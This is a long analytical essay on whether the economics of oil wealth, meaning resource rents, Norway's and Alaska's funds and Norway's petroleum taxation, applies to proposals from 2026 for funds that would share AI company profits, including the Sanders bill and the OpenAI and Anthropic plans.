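# Saving AI profits for later generations: what the economics of oil wealth can and cannot teach

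## The question and the proposals behind it

If artificial intelligence earns large profits for several decades, governments will have to decide how much of the gain people alive now should spend and how much they should leave to later generations. Oil-producing countries have faced that choice since the 1950s, and many have put part of their oil money into state-owned investment funds. In 2026 an American senator, a British member of parliament and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic suggested ways to share AI wealth. Most of these were funds similar to the oil funds, and the White House held talks about one.

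Nobody knows yet whether the AI profits will come. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) estimates that the major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. It also notes that earlier booms in canals, railways and the internet tended to end in a market fall, even when the technology lasted. Norway and Alaska, by contrast, knew they had oil before they argued about how to save the proceeds.

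### Rent, windfalls and funds

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource, a firm or an investor in its present use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, drilling and pumping it cost $30, including the return investors required before they put up the money. The other $40 is rent. A government could take $39 of it and the company would still pump the oil, because the remaining $31 would cover its costs and that return. If a tax took part of the $30 as well, the company would not drill the next field. Economists therefore regard rent as the part of an income that the public can claim with the least damage, which is why it matters so much how much of the profit from AI is rent.

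A windfall is a large gain that the recipient did not plan for. If a war abroad pushes the price of the same barrel to $100, the extra $30 is both a windfall and rent. But a country that has sold oil at a steady price for forty years collects rent every year without any windfall. The distinction matters for saving because a household that wins a prize once should put most of it aside if it wants to live better for long, while one that gets a permanent pay rise can spend the extra money as it arrives. AI profits could resemble either the prize or the pay rise.

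A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of financial assets held for a public purpose. Texas set up the first in the mid-19th century to pay for schools out of land sales, according to Prospect, and Kuwait followed in the 1950s with oil money. Patrick Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly twenty years, stresses in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that specific laws fix how money gets in, when it may come out and for what purpose.

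The AI proposals rely on two examples, Norway and Alaska. Norway founded its oil fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, in 1990. It holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of roughly 5.6 million Norwegians. The state draws on the fund for its ordinary budget, so people receive their share as public services or lower taxes rather than as cheques.

According to the Carnegie Council, Alaska started its Permanent Fund in 1976 and put 25 to 50 percent of the state's oil royalties into it. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to residents, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025, and it is set at $1,200 for 2026. Alaska's fund used to differ more from Norway's. Schena notes that the $91 billion fund now also helps finance Alaska's budget, especially when oil prices are low, so money paid out as dividends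 is money the state cannot spend on something else.

Both places invest their savings from oil in shares, bonds and other assets, so the value of those savings no longer depends mainly on the oil price.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced the most ambitious of the AI proposals, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026, S. 4825). It would impose a one-time tax on each large AI company, collected in shares rather than cash. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would fall by half. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

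The U.S. Senate's text of the act sets the threshold at $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The bill therefore covers much more than developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models. A firm with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business. A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares, and Congress could spend a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing.

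Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the fund at $7 trillion and puts the first payment at more than $1,000 a person. These figures are consistent, since the bill's 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. Finding the cash would be harder. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the payments would depend on company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit. The $7 trillion valuation also uses June 2026 share prices, which might well change under a law that halved every owner's claim.

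Sanders's fund would be banned from selling its holdings, unlike the Norwegian and Alaskan funds it is modeled on. Norway and Alaska exchange one risky asset, oil, for many others. Sanders's fund would permanently hold only AI companies, which is closer to leaving the oil in the ground and collecting a fee on each barrel.

In mid-August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

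### What the companies offered

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI and could pay its returns directly to them. Fortune (2026) reported that donated shares would seed the fund at no cost to taxpayers, but that the administration would probably need authorisation from Congress to hold the shares, or have to route them through a government-affiliated body.

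Axios' June report on Trump (2026) said that the idea's supporters in the industry were discussing donations of 1 to 5 percent stakes. In early July the Financial Times reported 5 percent for OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations very preliminary. According to GMA News, OpenAI wanted the other leading American developers to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware wrote that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

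Fortune put OpenAI's valuation at just over $850 billion in June, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $43 billion, or a one-time payment of $125 for each American. Even 5 percent of every company the Sanders bill would cover would be worth about $700 billion by the senator's figures, a tenth of what the bill would take. At the bill's payout rate, that comes to roughly $100 a person each year.

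Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more guarded than the bill suggests. The bill's findings list the company as a supporter that proposed a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived ...". The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a post that gathered nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, with a warning that they were not necessarily the company's own positions. Only the first half of the phrase is Anthropic's. The second half is in quotation marks in the post because the company was quoting someone else, and the words match the abstract of an outside researcher's paper in favour of such funds. Anthropic also made the idea conditional on the AI sector capturing an outsized share of wealth. The bill leaves out the inner quotation marks and the condition, and presents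 an idea from a survey of other people's ideas as a company proposal. It also lists Elon Musk as a supporter, though his quoted words are about federal cheques and do not mention a fund.

In June 2026, Anthropic set out its position in its *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). For the present economy, it recommends investment accounts for every American, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. It mentions AI sovereign wealth funds only in the part on unemployment beyond historical peaks, where they are listed with universal basic income among policies the company is "not yet ready to advocate". Money for these policies might come from taxes on capital gains, consumption or the use of AI. The accounts differ substantially from OpenAI's plan because people can draw down their own accounts, while a state-owned fund can last beyond the lifetimes of everyone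 who paid into it.

### The White House and Britain

President Donald Trump raised the idea of a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but according to Schena the administration has made little progress on it. The administration has bought stakes in companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, through some 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025. The income goes back to the government without any defined use. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that stakes in AI companies could make the public a partner in the industry, and Vice President JD Vance said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then been pressing the administration to adopt the idea for about a year. The Congressional Research Service found that the government had released no details as of July. Judging by *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a sceptical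 commentary, the idea was still one of several under discussion in October.

Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, argued on 30 August for a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains wherever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. It would grow out of the UK's Sovereign AI fund, which the government launched in 2026 with £500 million. His proposal is not government policy.

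The electricity grid is one of the public assets that Byrne (2026) discusses in *A Piece of the Machine*. Companies want to build data centres faster than Britain can connect them, and Byrne says that Microsoft and others have faced connection dates as late as 2033. Public rules ration access to the grid, so a company that gets a connection years early gains something valuable that it did not make. Of all the 2026 proposals, this is the closest to an oil lease, in which a state charges for access to a scarce resource it controls. Sanders claims more broadly that AI draws its value from everything people have written, drawn and coded, so the whole industry is in effect a public resource.

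### What the public thinks

The survey that supporters cite most is *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight. From 18 June to 29 June, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported legislation that would require AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It randomly assigned each respondent one of two versions of the question, only one of which named Sanders. The wider press reported the result in July.

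| | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in favour | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans in favour | 59% | 48% |

Chance alone could produce the five-point drop among all adults. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, and if each version of the question went to half of it, the margin on the difference between them is between five and six points. Support is too broad to be explained by sampling error, though the wording may have raised it, since "owned by the American public" is a friendly description of a compulsory transfer. The question was also about who should own the shares, so someone who wants the whole sum paid out next year and someone who wants it locked away for a century could both answer yes.

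Byrne cites a May survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London in which 65 percent of British respondents expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected them to be shared fairly.

### Three claims from oil

Proposals that cite Norway and Alaska draw on three pieces of advice that economists developed for oil wealth. Each depends on facts about oil that may not hold for AI.

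One is to invest the rent. The economist John Hartwick's rule holds that if a country puts all the rent from an exhaustible resource into lasting capital, its consumption need never fall. The reasoning depends on the resource running out. Each barrel sold leaves one fewer in the ground, so the seller has to build up another asset to stay as rich as before, but a developer that sells a million answers from an AI model still has the model. Cameron calls applying the oil fund approach to AI companies a square peg in a round hole, and this difference is one reason to doubt the comparison.

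Another proposal is to spend only the fund's return. If the fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation and the state spends 3 percent, the fund keeps its buying power and every later generation can draw the same amount. That seems fair if later generations will be about as well off as the present one. If AI makes them far richer, poorer people would be saving for richer ones under this rule, and the case for paying out more now becomes strong.

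The last is to beware the resource curse. Some researchers have found that countries rich in natural resources grow more slowly or have worse governments, though others dispute this. The usual explanation is that a state funded by resource rents does not have to answer to taxpayers, and the industry that supplies the money gains influence over it. With AI that influence could be stronger, because the government receiving the money might also need to stop a dangerous product. Axios remarked that the 5 percent offer would give Washington a vested interest when it weighs whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the same worry about public ownership in general, which it says "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". Sanders argues that ownership would instead give the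 public more control, because half the votes in each company would let it refuse what it does not want.

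## Which AI profits are economic rents

A government that wants to save the rent from AI first has to identify it. Company accounts report profit, which includes both rent and the return investors needed to put up their money. The two are fairly easy to separate for oil, because engineers know roughly what a field costs to develop and the price of a barrel is public. They are harder to separate for AI, because companies spend money well before they earn it, and many of them will fail.

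### Four kinds of income

If a developer owns data centres, trains models in them and sells access, some of its profit is the normal return on the buildings and chips, meaning the risk-adjusted return that investors must expect before they invest. Anyone with enough money can build another data centre, so competition tends to push returns on data centres down to about this level. If returns fall lower, investors put their money elsewhere.

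Another part of AI profits may repay the cost of research. Suppose a company spends $5 billion training a model. Once the model exists, the company gains by selling it at any price above the running cost, so almost everything customers pay beyond that cost looks like rent. But the company would not have spent the $5 billion if it had expected a price that barely covered the running cost. Economists call the income above the running cost quasi-rent.

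Economic rent is whatever an AI developer earns beyond what it needed for its equipment and research, and it can have two sources. Monopoly rent arises when something keeps rivals out, such as a patent, customers who would find it expensive to switch, or a scale of spending that nobody else can finance. Fixed-factor rent goes to the owner of something nobody can make more of, such as land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, add radio spectrum, orbital slots, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. They warn that certain factors only look fixed, since a high price for rare earths leads people to find more. A British site with an early grid connection is similar, because its advantage lasts only until engineers extend the grid.

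One way to tell these incomes apart is to imagine that, before the company had spent anything, the state announced it would take a certain part of the future income. If the company would then have stayed out, that part is normal return or quasi-rent. If it would have gone ahead, that part is rent, and the next question is whether rivals could supply the same thing if nothing stood in their way. The announcement has to come before the spending because, once the model exists, the company would keep selling it under almost any tax, and quasi-rent would look like rent.

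| Income | Example in AI | Would the company have invested without it? | Could rivals add supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal return | Ordinary earnings of a data centre | No | Yes |
| Quasi-rent | Sales that repay the training of a model | No | Yes, after similar research |
| Monopoly rent | Extra earnings from customers who cannot easily switch | Yes | Yes, if nothing shut them out |
| Fixed-factor rent | Extra earnings from a scarce site or dataset | Yes | No |

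### A worked example

Suppose a firm invests 100 in a new model and earns 30 a year after running costs. Assume for simplicity that the model never wears out. Because the venture is risky, investors require an expected return of 12 percent a year. For this firm alone, 12 of the 30 is a normal return and the other 18 is rent.

Now suppose that five firms each invested 100 and nobody could tell beforehand which would succeed. Two of them earn 30 a year, and three fail and earn nothing. Together they earn 60 a year on 500, which is 12 percent, so the industry as a whole has no rent. The 18 that each winner earns above a 12 percent return made it worth investing despite the risk of failure. If the firms had known in advance that a tax would take that 18, none of them would have invested. If four of the five had succeeded, they would have earned 120 on 500, or 24 percent. The industry would then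 have had a rent of 60 a year, or 15 for each winner.

A winning firm's accounts look the same in all these cases. Failed firms also tend to drop out of the statistics, so an economist who measured only the survivors would find a return of 30 percent and might conclude that the industry earned large rents.

Even after counting every failure, the size of the rent remains uncertain, because the 12 percent return that investors need is itself an estimate. AI shares might fall hardest in a general slump, when their owners can least afford the loss, so investors might need 20 percent. Most of a 24 percent return would then be compensation for risk. Investors may also have faced a risk of disaster that did not occur in the years measured. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a basic difficulty for any tax on rents, because tax authorities see the returns that companies earned, while the definition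 of rent depends on the returns that investors expected.

### Taxing rent and leaving the normal return alone

As with the barrel of oil, a tax on rent gives nobody a reason to invest less. A tax on the normal return leaves savers with less for postponing their spending, so they save less and the economy ends up with fewer machines. Korinek and Lockwood put this into a model in which output is

Y = A·K^γ·F^(1−γ)

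where A is productivity, K is capital that people can produce, F is a factor that nobody can produce, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market the owners of F receive a share 1 − γ of output. If γ is 0.8, they get a fifth of everything the economy makes, and the state could tax away nearly all of that without reducing F. The same tax on the other four fifths would shrink K over time. Tax collectors may be unable to tell K from F and have to charge one rate on both. If the state also cannot raise its consumption tax any further, the best single rate is higher than it would be without F, because part of the tax falls on something that cannot shrink.

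Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a reply to an earlier draft of their paper, points out that governments already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, including the normal return. He thinks such taxes may be worth the lost investment if they help people accept the economic system as legitimate. On that view, a state need not separate rent from the normal return before taxing profits. It would still need to estimate the rent to save that part and spend the rest.

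Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that can, in theory, isolate rent without anyone having to estimate the normal return. It is a cash-flow tax with full expensing, which means that a company deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it pays for it, with no further deduction for interest. At a rate of 50 percent, the firm from the example invests 100 and gets 50 back from the state, so its owners have put in 50. Each year it earns 30, pays 15 in tax and keeps 15, so the owners still get a return of 30 percent. In effect, the state has paid for half the project and gets half the income. On a project that earns exactly 12 a year, the state pays 50 and receives 6 a year. That 12 percent return only compensates the state for the risk, so the state gains only from projects that earn rent.

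Equal treatment of losses brings the failed rivals into the calculation. With five firms, the state pays out 250 and collects 15 a year from each of the two winners, which is again a 12 percent return and no gain. This is the right result because the industry had no rent to tax. But if the state refunds only the winners, which is roughly what happens when a bankrupt company has no later profits to set its losses against, investors across the five firms put in 400 and receive 30 a year. They would not have invested for that 7.5 percent return. Korinek and Lockwood say that equal treatment is hard to implement. A finance ministry would have to send cheques to failing companies and would attract claims for losses that never happened.

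The stock levy in the Sanders bill would also make the state a half owner, but the state would not refund half of what the companies had spent. It would therefore take half of the normal return, half of the quasi-rent and half of any rent.

### Who earns the rents now

Among AI companies, chip makers show the strongest sign of rent in their accounts. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, and operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. Some of the operating income repays earlier research, and investors in chip companies have backed many failures, but it is hard to believe that they needed the prospect of this much profit to fund NVIDIA. Much of the income is probably monopoly rent. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on the owners of computing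 equipment, which would discourage investment, from a tax on the rents of its producers, which would not.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, NVIDIA kept 74.8 percent of its revenue after the cost of making its products. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, gives a forecast of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter. With sales forecast at $130 billion, gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to about $93 billion.

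Developers look very different. Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts on 2 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

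The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of it is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate.

Anthropic may be earning rent despite an operating loss, because a developer's costs in any quarter include research on models it has yet to sell. But the loss leaves little for the public to collect at the moment. Under a cash-flow tax that started in 2026, the government might well pay Anthropic, since the company would deduct the cost of its own data centres as it built them.

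The premium for short-notice computing goes to cloud firms and others that already own working data centres. It is quasi-rent for those that built early in the hope of a shortage and a windfall for those that were merely lucky. The premium should shrink as new capacity opens. If electricity or sites run short instead, it will last longer, and more of it will go to whoever holds the grid connection. Cloud firms also pay a good deal of their income to NVIDIA. The largest of them accounted for $60.1 billion of its sales in the October quarter.

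NVIDIA's rent is less secure than one would infer from its margin. Part of the money spent on its chips comes from investors who fund developers and data centres because they expect large profits later. If they stop expecting those profits, chip orders will fall and NVIDIA will lose much of its rent.

For most countries, the rent may also go to foreign owners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, such as Britain, that uses foreign AI. The model separates the competitive return on robots from a licence fee that the country pays to the AI's foreign owner. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss the fee, but a tax on digital services sold in the country reaches it, as does a withholding tax on the payment abroad. The simulation assumes that the fee takes about an eighth of national output. Wossnig regards this as cautious and considers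 a quarter, or even close to half, possible. These are assumptions about a heavily automated economy. For comparison, NVIDIA's worldwide operating income, at the October rate, is about $310 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of American output.

### How long the rents last

A developer can charge more than its costs only while customers cannot get something as good elsewhere for less. The nearest substitutes are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open release a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and the gap had grown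 to 93 days by 3 December because nobody had released a better open model. Companies may have had stronger models in private, so the true lag could be longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at a little over four months and the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the closed leader's.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe investors' worry that models could become a commodity if open ones stay nearly as good at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins. They judge that two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can already do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its sales.

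A developer's rent may last longer than the three or four months by which open models trail. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, when open models were about that far behind. Price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the growth by about $600 million, or roughly a tenth. Many customers evidently pay for the newest model, and the leading developers replace it before open models match it. But the income a company needs to pay for the next model is quasi-rent. A developer could hold the lead for twenty years and earn very little rent if it had to spend nearly all its income on staying ahead.

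The two winners in the worked example could make up for the three losers only because they each earned 30 a year for ever. If their lead were short, and competition cut their earnings to the normal 12 after four years, each would be worth about 155 at a discount rate of 12 percent. Investors would then have spent 500 to create firms worth about 310.

The technology stays valuable when cheap copies appear, but most of that value passes to users through lower prices, and some goes to chip makers, since open models need hardware too. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value that new technology created between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that their share started at around 7 percent and then fell by about a fifth each year. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he also made estimates for major industries and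 again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction. An alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would be rich only until the recipe spread and gold became about as cheap as lead.

Today's chip profits do not fit Nordhaus's average. If NVIDIA's $310 billion a year were 7 percent of the value its chips create, that value would be about $4.4 trillion a year, and at 2.2 percent it would be $14 trillion. Either amount would show up clearly in the national accounts. It seems more likely that NVIDIA keeps a far larger share of the value it creates than past innovators did, or that its customers are paying now for value they expect later. Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over a whole economy, and a few firms may have kept a large share.

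### How much a state would have to capture

Even large AI profits would do little for the public if the state could claim only a small part of them. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calls that part effective public capture.  To measure it, a government would add up all its taxes, royalties and investment returns from AI, subtract its subsidies to AI, and divide by the capital income that AI generates. Nayebi then asks how productive AI must become before the state can afford a given payment to the public. In condensed form the threshold is

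γ* = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × m)]^σ

Here γ* is how productive AI must be on tasks that machines can do, as a multiple of today's automation. It is unrelated to the γ in Korinek and Lockwood's formula. In the formula here, b is the payment as a share of national output, Θ is public capture, and c is the share of AI income spent on operating and compliance costs. The exponent σ reflects how easily some tasks can replace others, and m combines the share of tasks that machines can do, general productivity and the economy's capital stock.

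Nayebi's main case is a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which is 11 percent of output, so b is 0.11. Nayebi sets c at 0.60 and σ at 0.66, and the other assumptions make m about 0.14. If the state captures 14.5 percent of AI profits, the effective rate of federal corporate income tax, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation to fund the payment. If the state captures 33 percent, AI must be 3.2 times as productive.

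The figure of 5.6 cannot be a real threshold, however. With 14.5 percent capture and 60 percent costs, the state receives 0.145 × 0.4, or 5.8 percent, of capital income. To pay out 11 percent of output, it would need capital income of 1.9 times output, and no economy can pay its capital owners more than it produces. At that rate of capture, the state could never afford the payment, however capable AI became. With 33 percent capture, the state receives 13.2 percent of capital income, so capital would have to earn 83 percent of output, compared with about a third today. This correction strengthens Nayebi's point that capture matters as much as capability.

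Nayebi also uses "AI rents" for all capital income from AI, including the normal return. If a state wanted a third of that income but would take only true rent, rent would have to make up at least a third of the income. Nayebi adds pure monopoly profit separately, in an extension where a few firms dominate, and finds that concentration makes the payment easier to fund because there is more profit to claim. If competition from open models and rival chips pushes prices down, users will gain at once, but a fund financed by AI rent will receive less.

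## The objection that AI is made, not found

Many critics of an AI fund reply that Norway and Alaska saved the proceeds of something already in the ground, while people have to invent AI. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, made this point against the Sanders bill in 2026. Norway's wealth came from oil and Canada's public pension fund from compulsory contributions, it wrote, but AI "is not a natural resource", and its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

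1. The public may take the rent from oil because nobody made the oil.
2. The supply of oil is fixed, so taking the rent deters nobody.
3. Private effort makes AI, and people will make less of it if they expect a smaller reward.
4. So the rules that countries follow for oil money do not apply to AI.

The argument combines a claim about justice, that the public has no right to AI profits, with a claim about incentives, that taking them would leave people worse off. Either could be true without the other. Seizing a retired singer's fortune could be unfair even if it discouraged no one from singing, and a fair tax on wages might still lead people to work less. Hoover mostly makes the incentive claim, warning that public ownership could reduce investment, push activity abroad and slow innovation, though it grants that such effects "may be modest in some industries".

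The conclusion is also too broad. Oil countries have rules for collecting money and rules for saving it, and the objection applies only to the rules for collecting it. Hartwick's rule, for example, does not specify who should own the rent.

### Who owns the oil

Oil does not belong to the public just because nobody made it. An American rancher can own the oil under the ranch and lease it to a driller for a royalty. Norway's state owns the country's offshore oil because a 1963 law made it the owner (Leerberg, Brøvig and Espeland, 2022). Companies found Ekofisk, the first big field, six years later.

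The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* objects that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds grew out of resources the state already controlled. Companies that drilled in the North Sea knew from the start that they did not own the oil, whereas the investors who paid for today's AI models expected to own them. But Norway also changed its terms after companies had invested. In 1975, after the oil price had roughly quadrupled, it added a special tax on top of ordinary company tax. Those companies had to pay it, and they kept drilling.

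Norway also justifies that tax partly by the "extraordinary returns" from production, according to *The petroleum tax system*, a guide by Norwegian Petroleum on a government website. That reason doesn't depend on who made the oil, and an AI company could earn extraordinary returns too. Norway has a similar tax on hydropower, according to Mats Hennum Johanson of the accounting firm Deloitte in *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum*. Hydropower relies on dams that companies build as well as on natural rivers.

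The fact that oil is found supports the public's claim to it less than the objection assumes. Because no private person can claim to have made oil, public ownership is easier to accept, but a legislature still has to choose it.

### How Norway pays for dry wells

The amount of oil under the sea is fixed, but somebody has to pay for the surveys and test wells needed to find it, and many wells are dry. If Norway took 78 percent of the income from every discovery and ignored the cost of failures, companies would stop looking.

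Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent by combining two taxes. A company with a profit of 100 pays 22 in ordinary company tax. It subtracts that 22 and pays a special tax of 71.8 percent on the remaining 78, which comes to 56. Companies can deduct exploration spending under both taxes, and since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax like the one Korinek and Lockwood describe.

Suppose a company that already earns profits in Norway drills two wells for 100 million kroner each. One is dry. The other finds oil that brings in 300 million after all other costs. The results below ignore the delay between spending and earning.

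| Million kroner | Company, with no tax | Company, under Norway's tax | Norwegian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two wells | −200 | −44 | −156 |
| Income from the oil | 300 | 66 | 234 |
| Gain | 100 | 22 | 78 |

The company earns a 50 percent return on its own money with or without the tax. If the state took 78 percent of the income without sharing the costs, the company would spend 200 to keep 66.

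A new company with no profits has nothing to deduct a dry well from, so the rules before 2022 gave such companies a refund. An explorer that spent 100 million on a dry well could claim 78 million from the state with the next year's tax assessment. In response to a complaint that this was an illegal subsidy, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Norwegian tax regime for petroleum exploration* (2018) argued that the refund changed only the timing of tax relief. Companies could already carry losses forward with interest and claim a refund for any that remained when they gave up. The ministry added that, before the refund existed, a shortage of cash could keep newcomers from exploring. More companies, and more varied ones, began exploring in the mid-2000s, although the ministry did not attribute this to the tax alone.

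The refund is less generous now. The oil producer Aker BP (2023) explains in its tax manual that the state repays special-tax losses the following November, while companies carry ordinary losses forward without interest. On a dry well costing 100 million, a newcomer gets 71.8 million back. It gets a further 6.2 million only if it later earns a profit. Johanson expected the change to hurt explorers that never find anything. According to the law firm BAHR's *Norwegian Government proposes to change the current petroleum tax system*, the oil industry and Norway's Oil Taxation Office wanted both taxes to work on a cash-flow basis, but the government preferred to keep ordinary company tax similar for all industries.

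Norway's parliament plainly believes that rewards affect supply. When oil demand collapsed in 2020, it temporarily let companies deduct 124 percent of new investments from the special tax because it feared they would postpone profitable projects.

The state also owns direct stakes in oil fields. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* forecast that these would bring in 239 billion kroner in 2025, compared with 373 billion from taxes. The stakes are the closest Norwegian equivalent to Sanders's public shareholding, but the state pays its share of the costs like any other partner.

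Oil supply responds to reward, but Norway still takes 78 percent of oil profits because it bears most of the cost of failed exploration. A government that taxed AI the same way would have to pay for much of the research that fails. The tax would also be harder to run, because nobody quotes a market price for an AI model that a company uses inside its own search engine. Many oil companies sell their crude to sister companies, but a Norwegian council can work out the market price of that oil, and Norway taxes the companies on that price.

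### What the AI companies did not make

AI companies built their models but trained them on other people's work. The Sanders bill states that AI "derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), Sanders calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil". If he is right, some of AI's value comes from a resource the companies found rather than made.

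RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) separates two claims that the bill's supporters mix. One belongs to the people whose work went into the models, and the other to society as a whole. The bill's findings say that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and scientists. But if a company took a novel without permission, it owes money to the novelist. Under the bill, an American who had never published anything would get a full share, while a novelist in Lagos would get nothing. UnHerd similarly points out that companies did not train AI only on Americans, or on all Americans equally.

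According to RadicalxChange, an internal Anthropic memo from 2021, disclosed in a copyright lawsuit, proposed paying people a fraction of the profits from models their data helped train. No company has done this. A developer that paid for its data would compete with others that trained on the same material for free.

The claim of society as a whole is older. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI, argued in *Boston Review* in 2000 that most income is a return on shared knowledge. Comparing rich and poor countries, he saw that people in poor countries had less to work with, above all less stored knowledge of technology and organisation, and were no lazier. He concluded that this "social capital" must produce about 90 percent of income in a country like the United States, and that one could defend a 90 percent flat tax on moral grounds. He suggested a rate of 70 percent,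 enough at the time to pay for all government programmes and $8,000 a year for every inhabitant.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly developed a similar argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They used the economist Robert Solow's finding that technological change accounted for nearly 90 percent of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 (reported in Democracy Uprising's *Spreading the Wealth*, 2008). They argue that if people today are rich mainly because of what earlier generations learned, society has a strong claim on the wealth.

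The 90 percent figures are weaker than they look. Suppose a worker would produce 10 without inherited knowledge and 100 with it. By Simon's method, knowledge accounts for 90. But the knowledge would produce nothing without a worker, so by the same method the worker accounts for all 100. The shares add up to 190, so the method cannot divide the product between them. Solow's figure measures growth that extra machines and working hours could not explain, but some of that growth came from inventions that people made and were paid for within those same forty years. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, also accuses Alperovitz and Daly of greatly undervaluing individual thought.

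Bradley Watson (2009) raised another objection in his review of the book for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*. If past generations created the wealth, he argued, then they have the moral claim to it, and people alive today do not. He meant this as a reason to leave wealth where it is, but it also counts against spending the money now. If the knowledge was inherited from past generations, Americans alive in 2026 have no better claim to its proceeds than Americans born in 2080. Anyone who accepts the inheritance argument therefore has more reason to want a fund that saves than one that pays out large dividends at once.

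To my mind the best reply to the whole line of argument comes from economics.

Anyone training a model could read the same public web pages. If five developers all have the same free text, none of them can charge extra for it, because the others would undercut it, so the benefit goes to users in lower prices. Similarly, a brewery needs water but earns no rent from water that every other brewery can use. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, argues that AI models would be worthless without the public's data. Even if so, this does not explain why one company earns more than its rivals. An oil company, by contrast, has a licence that keeps everyone else out of the field.

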